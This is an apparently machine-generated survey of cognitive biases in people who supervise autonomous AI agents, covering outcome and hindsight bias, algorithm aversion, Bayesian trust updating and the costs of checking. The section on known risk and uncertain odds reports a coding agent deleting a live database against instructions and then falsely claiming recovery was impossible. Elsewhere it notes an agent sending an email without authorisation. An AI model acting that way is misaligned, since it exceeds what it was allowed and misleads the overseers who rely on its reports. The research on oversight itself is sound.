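# Cognitive biases in supervising autonomous AI under uncertainty and risk

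## What it means to supervise an AI under uncertainty, and what counts as a bias

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person choosing each step. Its supervisor is whoever approves, monitors, corrects or overrides it, or decides how much to delegate to it. A developer who leaves a coding agent to rework a company's database is a supervisor, and so is an office manager who lets an agent answer the mail. Neither knows exactly how often the agent fails. They see some of its results, guess at the causes, and decide from that how much to trust it next time.

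Psychologists and behavioural economists have studied judgements of this kind for more than half a century, mostly in settings without AI. They have described many cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgement or choice from a stated standard. The standard might be Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, or the action with the lowest expected loss. Researchers have to establish separately for each bias whether it gets weaker, stays the same or gets stronger when people judge an AI.

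### The supervisor's loop

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots as a cycle of five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined how well this cycle fits AI coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw how they supervise. Teaching had largely merged into planning, because a written plan already serves as the agent's instructions. Monitoring had split into watching the agent run, waiting while it ran, and reviewing the finished work. While waiting, developers often didn't look at the agent at all. "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube," one said. When the researchers sorted 1,114 excerpts from developers' discussions on Reddit by stage, 366 concerned review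 and 73 concerned monitoring. These counts measure how often developers discussed each stage, not how long they spent on it, but they fit what the researchers saw in the sessions.

To study bias, it helps to divide the same work into steps where judgement can go wrong. The supervisor delegates a task, watches the agent (or doesn't), sees a result, infers what caused it, updates their trust, and adjusts the amount of checking or the agent's freedom before delegating again. An error at one step affects the next. Suppose an agent edits a shop's checkout page, and the page breaks because a colleague changed the test database that morning. A supervisor who blames the agent will trust it less and check it more, but the fault will still be there.

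Supervisors do make these adjustments. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their oversight with risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. One had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, so trust can change without first-hand experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions and give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

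*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Sheridan's work to argue that the more a process runs by itself, the less a supervisor can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly complained that following the agent too closely had turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Advice and delegated action

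Much of the experimental evidence concerns a simpler situation than supervising an agent. Biswas (2026) points out in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* that participants in the usual laboratory study see one AI suggestion and decide whether to accept it. Nothing happens until the person acts, whereas an agent acts first and its supervisor has to notice a mistake early enough to do something about it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, watching and reacting did not prevent the agent from sending an email without authorisation. Nearly all the participants regretted delegating to the agent.

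Results about advice may therefore not carry over. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, measured separately how often aviators handed a subtask to automation and how often they complied with it. They delegated more in fast-changing subtasks such as tracking, and a heavier mental workload made them comply more. Their trust in automation predicted neither behaviour, so studies that only measure trust with a questionnaire may not show how much people will delegate or comply.

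### Heuristics, biases and the critics

The modern study of bias starts with Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They argued that people estimate probabilities with a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case (representativeness), and how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). They also start from an initial number and adjust it too little (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman called these shortcuts "quite useful", but most of their article is about the mistakes they produce.

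In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read short personality sketches of people said to come from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Half the participants were told that the group had 70 engineers, and the other half that it had 30. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition, but both halves gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, they put the chance at 50% regardless of the mix. A supervisor would make the same mistake by attributing an incident to an agent's blunder because it looks like a typical one, without considering how often the agent blunders.

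People also neglect sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates whether a hospital with 45 births a day or one with 15 would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would, because small samples vary more, but 53 students said the two would be about the same and only 21 chose the smaller one. In another problem, people judge which of two colours dominates an urn that holds them in a ratio of two to one. A draw of 4 red and 1 white makes the odds 8 to 1 for red, while a draw of 12 red and 8 white makes them 16 to 1. Most people still find the smaller draw more convincing, because 80% of it is red compared with 60% of the larger one. People's odds in such problems also tend to be far less extreme than the correct ones, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. The founding article thus reported people underweighting evidence as well as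 overweighting it, so we should not expect supervisors to err in only one direction.

Later work has qualified some of these claims. In a 2025 review of biases relevant to AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang report that people underweight base rates (the background frequency of an event) rather than ignore them. They also note that researchers have named over 200 biases, with duplicate names and no good scheme for sorting them. With a list that long, a supervisor could find a bias label for almost any decision.

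The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made a sustained case against the programme. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a bias as a systematic gap between people's average judgement and a true value or norm. Gigerenzer disputes the norm, because a statistical rule rests on assumptions, and departing from the rule may be sensible where these fail. He adds that some errors come from the way experimenters present the numbers. Only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer when they got the figures as conditional probabilities. After training in how to turn these into counts of people (so many women in every hundred), 87% could.

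The training result supports both camps, because four in five specialists got the answer wrong in the format they started from. The camps are also closer than their polemics suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, credit Tversky and Kahneman with drawing psychologists' attention to heuristics and helping to create behavioural economics, but complain that this work made heuristics look like something to avoid. Under Gigerenzer's alternative, ecological rationality, researchers ask in which environments a shortcut works. That is also a good question to ask about a supervisor's habits, some of which may turn out to suit the environment they are used in.

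### Known risk and uncertain odds

A roulette player faces known risk because the possible outcomes and their odds are fixed and public. A supervisor normally has to estimate the odds, perhaps from a benchmark, other people's experience or a few dozen tasks, and may be unsure whether the agent fails once in twenty tasks or once in two hundred.

The situation is worse when nobody can list the possible outcomes, which is what Gigerenzer, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, calls uncertainty. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to treat earlier incidents as warnings. A supervisor who had carefully estimated the rate of coding errors might still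 not have listed a false report about the backups as a possible outcome.

Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for expected-utility theory, thought it binding only in "small worlds" where every possible state and consequence is known. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, an openly partisan history of the dispute, recalls that Savage called it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen events could happen. Numerical standards can still show that a supervisor has misjudged routine failures, but they are much weaker grounds for calling a supervisor biased for keeping an agent away from the live database altogether.

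### Updating a failure rate

Suppose a supervisor takes on a new agent and expects it, without much confidence, to fail on one task in twenty. Statisticians commonly write such a belief as a Beta distribution. It has two numbers, *a* and *b*, which behave like counts of failures and successes already seen, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1,19) has an average of 1/20 and as much weight as about twenty observed tasks. To update the belief by Bayes' rule, the supervisor adds one to *a* for each failure and one to *b* for each success.

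If the first task fails, the estimate should nearly double, to 2/21, or 9.5%. If the agent instead fails 4 of its first 200 tasks, the belief becomes Beta(5,215), with an average of 2.3%, and one more failure raises the average to 6/221, or 2.7%.

| Evidence so far | Estimated failure rate | After one more failure | After one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,19), no tasks yet | 5.0% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
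| The same prior, then 4 failures in 200 tasks | 2.27% | 2.71% | 2.26% |

The same event justifies a jump of 4.5 percentage points in one case and less than half a point in the other. Overcorrection means changing trust or strategy by more than the evidence warrants, so diagnosing it requires knowing the record as well as the size of the reaction.

The right-hand columns also show that, starting from 5%, a failure moves the estimate 19 times as far as a success does. Bayes' rule therefore implies that trust in any mostly reliable system should drop quickly and recover slowly, so finding that pattern does not by itself establish a bias.

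The counting rule assumes that the failure rate is steady and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. AI agents can break these assumptions. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that first tried to read a script from the wrong location, and later reported a piece of setup as missing although it had already inspected the code that contained it. A false claim that stays in an agent's working context can mislead its later steps. On two archives of agent runs, forecasts that used an agent's earlier errors outperformed those that ignored them. One archive held 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures; the other held coding sessions whose error labels were still provisional. The analysis was exploratory, but if failures do cluster, the risk just after one is higher than the Beta estimate. A supervisor who watches closely for the rest of the afternoon after a failure and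 relaxes the next day may then be judging the risk better than the formula does, using the kind of shortcut Gigerenzer would defend.

To count failures, a supervisor also has to know which tasks failed. In Biswas's model, people learn whether an AI's answer is correct only by verifying it, and unverified use leaves a noisier and more favorable impression. If checks catch 60% of failures and the supervisor never hears of the rest, a true failure rate of 3.3% will look like 2%.

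### When a check is worth its cost

A belief about the failure rate does not yet settle what to do. For that, the supervisor needs a rule about cost:

*Check when (probability of failure) × (loss if the failure goes through) × (chance that the check catches it) is greater than (cost of the check).*

Suppose an uncaught failure in a task costs $5,000, a check catches 60% of failures in time, and each check costs $40 of someone's attention. At a failure rate of 2%, a check saves 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $60 on average, which is more than it costs. At 1%, it saves only $30. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the failure rate is above about 1.3%. If the supervisor skips the check at 1% and the task then fails, the company loses $5,000, but skipping the check was still the right decision. Rating that decision lower because of the loss would be outcome bias, which is judging a decision by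 its result beyond what the result reveals about the decision's quality.

The two standards combine in ways that are easy to misread. Suppose the supervisor starts from Beta(1,19) and eventually learns of every failure. After 55 clean tasks in a row, the estimated failure rate has fallen to 1/75 and checking no longer saves money. If task 56 fails, the estimate rises to 2.6%, a check is worth $79, and the supervisor should keep checking until 74 more tasks have come out clean. On these assumptions, those 74 checks are the cheapest policy, even though they would look like panic to a colleague.

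Not checking an AI's work can be just as defensible. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) borrows a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics and proposes that people tend to over-rely on an AI when engaging with the task is not their best strategy. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* analyses data from a flight simulation in which people had monitored an automated task poorly, seemingly out of complacency. Compared with the model's most efficient way to divide attention, participants who worked with constantly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

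The rule is a simplification, and its catch rate deserves the most suspicion. A supervisor who spots an error in advice can reject it, but an agent may already have acted on the error, for example by sending an email. The catch rate also depends on effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives an illustrative formula for detection, 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *s* is the effort spent. With *α* at 1, one unit of effort catches 67% of errors and a second unit raises that only to 80%, so supervisors are really choosing how hard to look. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) derives the corresponding result for whole organisations, in which the lowest-cost level of automation falls as failures become more likely or more harmful.

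The rule also omits the value of the information gained from checking. Checking a new agent's work at an apparent loss may give the supervisor information about its failure rate that will improve every later decision. When an agent has a long record, another check adds little information, and the same habit starts to look wasteful.

### What "persists" and "intensifies" mean

A bias persists when people supervise AI if it is about its usual size, and intensifies if it is larger than in a matched case without AI. Writers on AI oversight can conflate these claims, which require different evidence.

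Suppose observers rate a person's decision 12 points lower on a 100-point scale when it happens to turn out badly than when the same decision turns out well. If the gap is also about 12 points when an AI makes the decision, outcome bias has persisted. If the gap is 20 points, it has intensified. A study that included only AI decisions could measure the 20-point gap, but it could not show whether the same observers would have had an equally large gap when judging a person. Researchers also need to compare the gaps rather than the overall ratings. If people rate an AI 15 points lower whatever the result, they dislike the AI, and their outcome bias may be no stronger than usual.

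The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that people whose AI system gives wrong advice are 30–60% more likely to err than people who get no advice. This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show whether people defer more to a mistaken machine than to a mistaken colleague. Testing that would require a third group that receives the same wrong advice from a person.

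Matching is difficult because some differences between AI and people are real. An agent's mistake is evidence about every copy that runs on the same model, while a bookkeeper's mistake is only weak evidence about other bookkeepers, so a stronger reaction to the agent may be correct. To show that a bias has intensified, researchers have to work out how large a reaction the evidence warrants in each case, and then find that people exceed it by more when an AI is involved.

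## Judging an AI's decision by how it turned out

Suppose an agent runs the usual tests on an update to a company's payment software, finds nothing wrong and installs it overnight. In the morning, customers can't pay. The agent's supervisor will probably feel that it shouldn't have installed the update. But the agent could have taken the same steps on the same evidence another night without breaking anything, and nobody would have questioned them.

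Outcome bias and hindsight bias can both distort a supervisor's judgement of an AI's decision. Hindsight bias makes people think a known result was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists described both biases in experiments about surgery and colonial wars, long before people supervised AI agents.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people let a result affect their judgment of a decision even when this can't be justified. Sometimes it can be, because a result can be evidence. If a patient dies after an operation, an outsider can reasonably suspect that the doctor had seen signs that it was too dangerous. Baron and Hershey therefore gave participants everything the decision maker knew, including the odds. The result then provided no further information about the quality of the decision, so any effect on the ratings was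 bias.

Twenty undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated his decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher. The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

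Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. When the patient himself had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought that outcomes *should* count, so the bias was consistent with their own standard. Only 44 leaned towards thinking that outcomes should not count, and they too rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations.

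Medical stories leave some doubt about what the doctor knew, so Baron and Hershey also tried gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. When he took the certain $200 instead, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have paid. Similarly, a supervisor who decides not to give an agent a task could look wise or foolish depending on how a colleague's agent does on the same task.

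In another of their experiments, on delegation, students in a decision-making class that Baron taught imagined that a classmate was choosing gambles for both of them, and said how willing they would be to let the classmate choose again. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty more, but sensible if it was black. Yet students tended to become more willing to delegate after the mistake and less willing after the sensible choice. Among those who saw the classmate win both times, 13 became more willing and 1 less. Among those who saw two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. About half in each group didn't change.

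### Hindsight bias

Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds, but a supervisor seldom has them in writing and must reconstruct how risky a task looked beforehand. People do this badly once they know the result, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked them for the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some students also read which outcome had supposedly occurred. Students without this information put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred thought it more likely than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

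Asking people to ignore what they knew barely helped. Students who tried to answer as if they had never heard the outcome still rated it 9.2 points too high. When they guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Anyone who reviews a colleague's decision after an incident has to make the same kind of guess.

Fischhoff also asked readers to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkas had won and 4.28 among those given no outcome. An agent's log contains many details of this kind. A skipped test that would seem minor if the payment system had kept running can look like a clear warning to someone who knows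 that it went down.

In the earlier cost example, a supervisor was right to skip a $40 check when the agent failed on 1% of tasks. Suppose the task then fails, and everyone now remembers the risk as 5%. At that rate the check would have been worth $150, so skipping it looks negligent. Hindsight bias alone produces this verdict. A manager who also marks the decision down because it ended badly adds outcome bias.

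FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the "ignore the outcome" experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures are a 2024 study by Pinto and a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, *Hindsight Bias*. Both also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may come from related work and be weaker evidence than two independent failures. The bias is probably real, but supervisors and their managers shouldn't always expect the 10.8-point effect that Fischhoff found.

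Hindsight bias may also be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), reports that people in the original work misremembered their old estimates even when they had only learned facts about *other* objects of the same kind. The same people got better at estimating new objects. After an incident, a supervisor may therefore remember their earlier risk estimate as higher than it was, yet estimate future risk more accurately. But the false memory distorts their judgement of the earlier decision and their sense of how often they are surprised. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that a past that seems free of surprises may be followed by many.

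### When the decision goes to an algorithm

All of these participants judged people or historical events. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) tested whether outcome bias changes when an algorithm makes the choice. The details and numbers below come from an earlier version of the study in Ismagilova's doctoral thesis, *Human technology interaction* (2023).

In the experiment, a "principal" owns some money and a "manager" (the paper's "agent") manages it. The manager can put none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it into a risky asset, which has a one-third chance of gaining 250% and otherwise loses everything, for an average gain of 16.7%. The manager can also leave the choice to an algorithm. The principal sees how much was invested and whether the manager or the algorithm chose, then rewards or penalises the manager by up to 50 points. Some principals do this before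 learning the result and others afterwards. Because the odds are fixed, the principal can't tell from the result whether the investment was a good idea.

Ismagilova recruited 901 people in the UK and analysed 401 evaluations. Principals who didn't yet know the result gave 20.6 points on average. Those who had seen a success gave 32.4, and those who had seen a failure gave 11.4. The 21-point gap between success and failure is substantial on a 100-point scale, but knowing the result explained only about 7% of the variation in rewards.

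Ismagilova had expected a smaller gap when the manager delegated, on the theory that a manager who leaves the choice to an algorithm is less responsible for what follows. Her regression gives these average rewards:

| Who chose the investment | Before the result | After a success | After a failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 22.0 | 33.5 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| The algorithm | 19.3 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

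Outcome bias clearly persisted, since principals rewarded luck whether or not an algorithm had made the choice, but it is much less certain that the bias intensified. It was 2.7 points larger with the algorithm, a difference that chance could easily produce. A rough calculation from the thesis's standard errors gives a 95% interval from 13 points smaller to 18 points larger. That range includes the algorithm more than halving the bias and nearly doubling it, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

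Principals may have treated delegation differently in one respect. When managers chose for themselves and lost, principals judged them more harshly the more the managers had invested. Ismagilova found no such pattern after delegation, but only 73 of the 401 evaluations, spread across all the conditions, involved stakes of three quarters or more. Managers did not use the algorithm to avoid blame. About half delegated whether or not the principal would see the result before evaluating them.

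The study's design limits how far its results apply to supervising AI. The algorithm drew at random from choices that people had made in an earlier session, so it had no skill to judge. The principals rewarded the manager, never the algorithm, which puts them closer to a company judging a supervisor who handed a task to an AI. Rewards are also an imperfect measure of how principals rated a decision, because a principal who has just won money may simply feel generous. However, Ismagilova cites earlier studies of personnel decisions and medical resource allocation in which people judged AI decision makers themselves and still showed outcome bias.

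### Telling skill from luck

A laboratory experiment with 114 students at the University of Mannheim is closer to the supervisor's situation, because participants repeatedly chose whether to rely on a person or an algorithm. In each session, the student who scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others invested with either this student or an algorithm for ten blocks of six rounds.

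In each round, both fund managers bought either a bond that paid €3 or a stock that paid €5 or €1. At the start of each block, the stock was randomly assigned a good state, in which it paid €5 with a probability of 70%, or a bad state, in which it did so with a probability of 30%. Nobody knew which, so the fund managers had to infer the state from the payoffs, which the algorithm did using Bayes' rule. A fund manager who was certain of the good state would be right to buy the stock, because it then paid €3.80 on average, but would still get only €1 in 30% of rounds.

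This let the researchers split each payoff into skill and luck. Skill was a choice's average payoff given the information available at the time, and luck was the rest. The algorithm earned €0.58 more per block than the human fund managers, nearly all of it through skill. But luck was the main reason in 65% of the cases where one beat the other in a single block. The investors saw every choice and every payoff, so they could have judged the choices directly. Instead, they moved towards whoever had had a lucky block, and the researchers could detect no effect of skill.

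Investors made this mistake about both the human and the algorithm. An extra euro in the algorithm's total earnings made them about 3.3 percentage points more likely to choose it, and an extra euro in the human's made them less likely to by about the same amount. They reacted 20–60% more strongly when the algorithm fell behind than when it was ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also showed no sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err, because they were no quicker to leave the algorithm after an error.

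Participants' confusion still slowed their shift to the algorithm, the better fund manager, because they were watching the noisier of two signals. When fees were equal, 56% chose the algorithm at the start, before they had seen anything. This share fell to 44% about halfway through and reached 63% only in the last two blocks.

### When results are fair evidence

If the investors had seen only the payoffs, they would have had little else to judge by. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, examined when judging by results is justified, and their 1988 article already contains much of an answer. It depends on how much the decision maker knew that the judge doesn't. Baron and Hershey write that it is reasonable for someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident to suspect a bad decision. Results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their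 evaluators about what they knew.

A small calculation shows how much a single result can be worth. Suppose a supervisor has a new AI system that is either good, succeeding on 90% of tasks, or poor, succeeding on 70%, and considers the two equally likely. If the first task fails, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(poor | failure) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 75%.

If it succeeds,

*P*(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 56%.

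One failure lowers the supervisor's confidence that the system is good from 50% to 25%, while one success raises it only from 50% to 56%. After an initial failure, the system needs five successes in a row before it is more likely to be good than not.

The supervisor has to rely on the result here because the decision behind it is hidden. Now suppose that each system makes one decision per task, either sound or unsound. Sound decisions fail 5% of the time, through bad luck, and unsound ones fail 55% of the time. If the good system decides soundly on 90% of tasks and the poor one on 50%, their failure rates are 10% and 30%, as before.

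If the supervisor can tell from the agent's working whether a decision is sound, a sound decision makes it 36% likely that the system is poor (0.5 out of 0.5 + 0.9). This remains true if the task then fails, because sound decisions fail through bad luck equally often in good and poor systems. The supervisor should therefore think *better* of the system after this failure than before the task. An unsound decision makes it 83% likely that the system is poor, even if the task succeeds.

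Real reviews fall somewhere between these extremes. The table shows what a supervisor should believe when a review finds the decision sound, depending on how often such reviews are right.

| What the supervisor has to go on | Chance of "poor" after a failure | Chance of "poor" after a success | Difference the result should make |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result only | 75% | 44% | 31 points |
| A review that is right 80% of the time | 61% | 38% | 23 points |
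| A review that is right 95% of the time | 45% | 36% | 9 points |
| A review that is always right | 36% | 36% | none |

The case for judging by results is therefore strong when a system returns only an answer, and it weakens as the supervisor sees more of the reasoning and information behind that answer. Baron and Hershey's participants, in the bottom row, had everything the decision maker had, so the result should have made no difference to them. The Mannheim investors had nearly as much. A supervisor with an agent's full log may have much less to go on than they think, if the log is too long to read properly or if the agent's written reasoning leaves out what drove its choice.

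A long run of results matters even in the bottom row. The example assumes that the supervisor knows what a sound decision looks like and how often it fails. If decisions that look sound keep failing, the supervisor should start to doubt their idea of what a sound decision is. Baron and Hershey also accept that people can learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions.

Hindsight bias is a bigger problem for the review itself. Supervisors often open the log because something has gone wrong, so they know the outcome before they read it. If that leads them to judge a sound decision unsound, they will estimate an 83% chance that the system is poor, when the correct figure is 36%. Their estimate would have been closer without the log, because the failure alone implies a 75% chance.

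## Turning away from an AI after seeing it fail

The Mannheim investors were not especially likely to stop using the algorithm after an error, but the best-known experiments on the subject found that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when the alternative is worse.

### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants received eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile rank each had reached among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. A quarter of the participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw both their own results and the model's. Another quarter saw only their own results, another only the model's, and the rest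 saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile.

The model's practice forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments where people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better,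 and this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

The most useful experiment for testing whether people react more strongly to an algorithm's errors than to a person's had 354 people bet on either the model or an earlier participant. Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it by about 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Seeing the other person's results lowered confidence in that person by only about 0.18 points, although the person's errors were larger. The difference suggests a stronger reaction to the algorithm, but participants had also expected more of the model, so they had more reason to be disappointed.

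Their expectations had in fact been wildly optimistic. The table compares what people believed with how the forecasters really did.

| Share of forecasts | Belief of people who had seen no results | Belief of people who had seen both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: model within 5 percentiles | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Students: participant within 5 percentiles | 37% | 32% | 14% |
| Airlines: model exactly right | 61% | 32% | 12% |
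| Airlines: participant exactly right | 33% | 17% | 4% |

People were therefore right to lose confidence in the model, and they should have lost more. On average, they still thought the model was more accurate than they were. But most people who had seen the model's results made the mistake of betting on the human anyway. People who were equally confident in both forecasters also tended to choose the human. Some individuals may have rated themselves above the model despite the averages, and people gave most of these ratings after betting, but it is hard to explain their choices by a low opinion of the model alone.

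### Before the first mistake

Other researchers have found that people prefer algorithms. In Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), *Algorithm appreciation*, participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured

*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*,

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. When people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. The results were similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers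 to predict the last of these results, and on average they predicted the opposite.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing participants any results beforehand, and 88% bet on the algorithm over another person. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% still chose the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that people without performance data preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cited the 2015 experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, when those experiments examined how people respond after seeing an algorithm err.

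People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates, so participants should have adopted it in place of their own guesses. They gave it a weight of 0.34, where 1 means adopting the advice completely. Participants gave advice from one random person a weight of 0.24, when the best weight would have been about 0.5.

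More recent reviews find no single attitude to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They think resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which MIT Sloan reports covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for a personal touch. Otherwise they prefer humans. A supervisor might therefore start out favourable to an agent that reconciles invoices but wary of one that answers bereaved customers.

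These averages measure which source people prefer, but not how much a failure changes that preference. Far fewer experiments test the effect of failure, and their results conflict. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, cite two earlier studies in which bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more sharply than on a human adviser. However, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller found no aversion immediately after bad advice from an otherwise good adviser, and their estimates suggested that appreciation of the algorithm grew over successive decisions. With only 87 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

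### Which mistakes drive people away

Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of mistake people see. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, presented in 2026 by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes put participants off a predictive model in an estimation task, and a large language model in a reasoning task, more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. In both experiments, participants also avoided another person after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. If that holds up, blatant mistakes put people off AI, but no more than they put them off other people. The researchers also repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion and found signs that blatant mistakes contributed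 to its result. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how closely the reactions to people and algorithms matched.

A supervisor who reacts mainly to obvious mistakes may drop the wrong agent. Suppose one agent fails on 4% of tasks, but its failures are so obvious that a check catches 90% of them. Another fails on only 2%, but a check catches just 30% of its failures. If every task is checked and each uncaught failure costs $5,000, uncaught failures cost an average of $20 per task with the first agent and $70 with the second. But the supervisor sees about six times as many failures from the first agent and will probably think it is much worse.

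People can easily confuse a blatant mistake with a mistake on an easy task. AI systems often fail at things people find simple and succeed at things people find hard. One might expect failures on simple tasks to be more alarming. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 people and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

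Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, someone who cares only about average earnings should bid the tool's chance of success times 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

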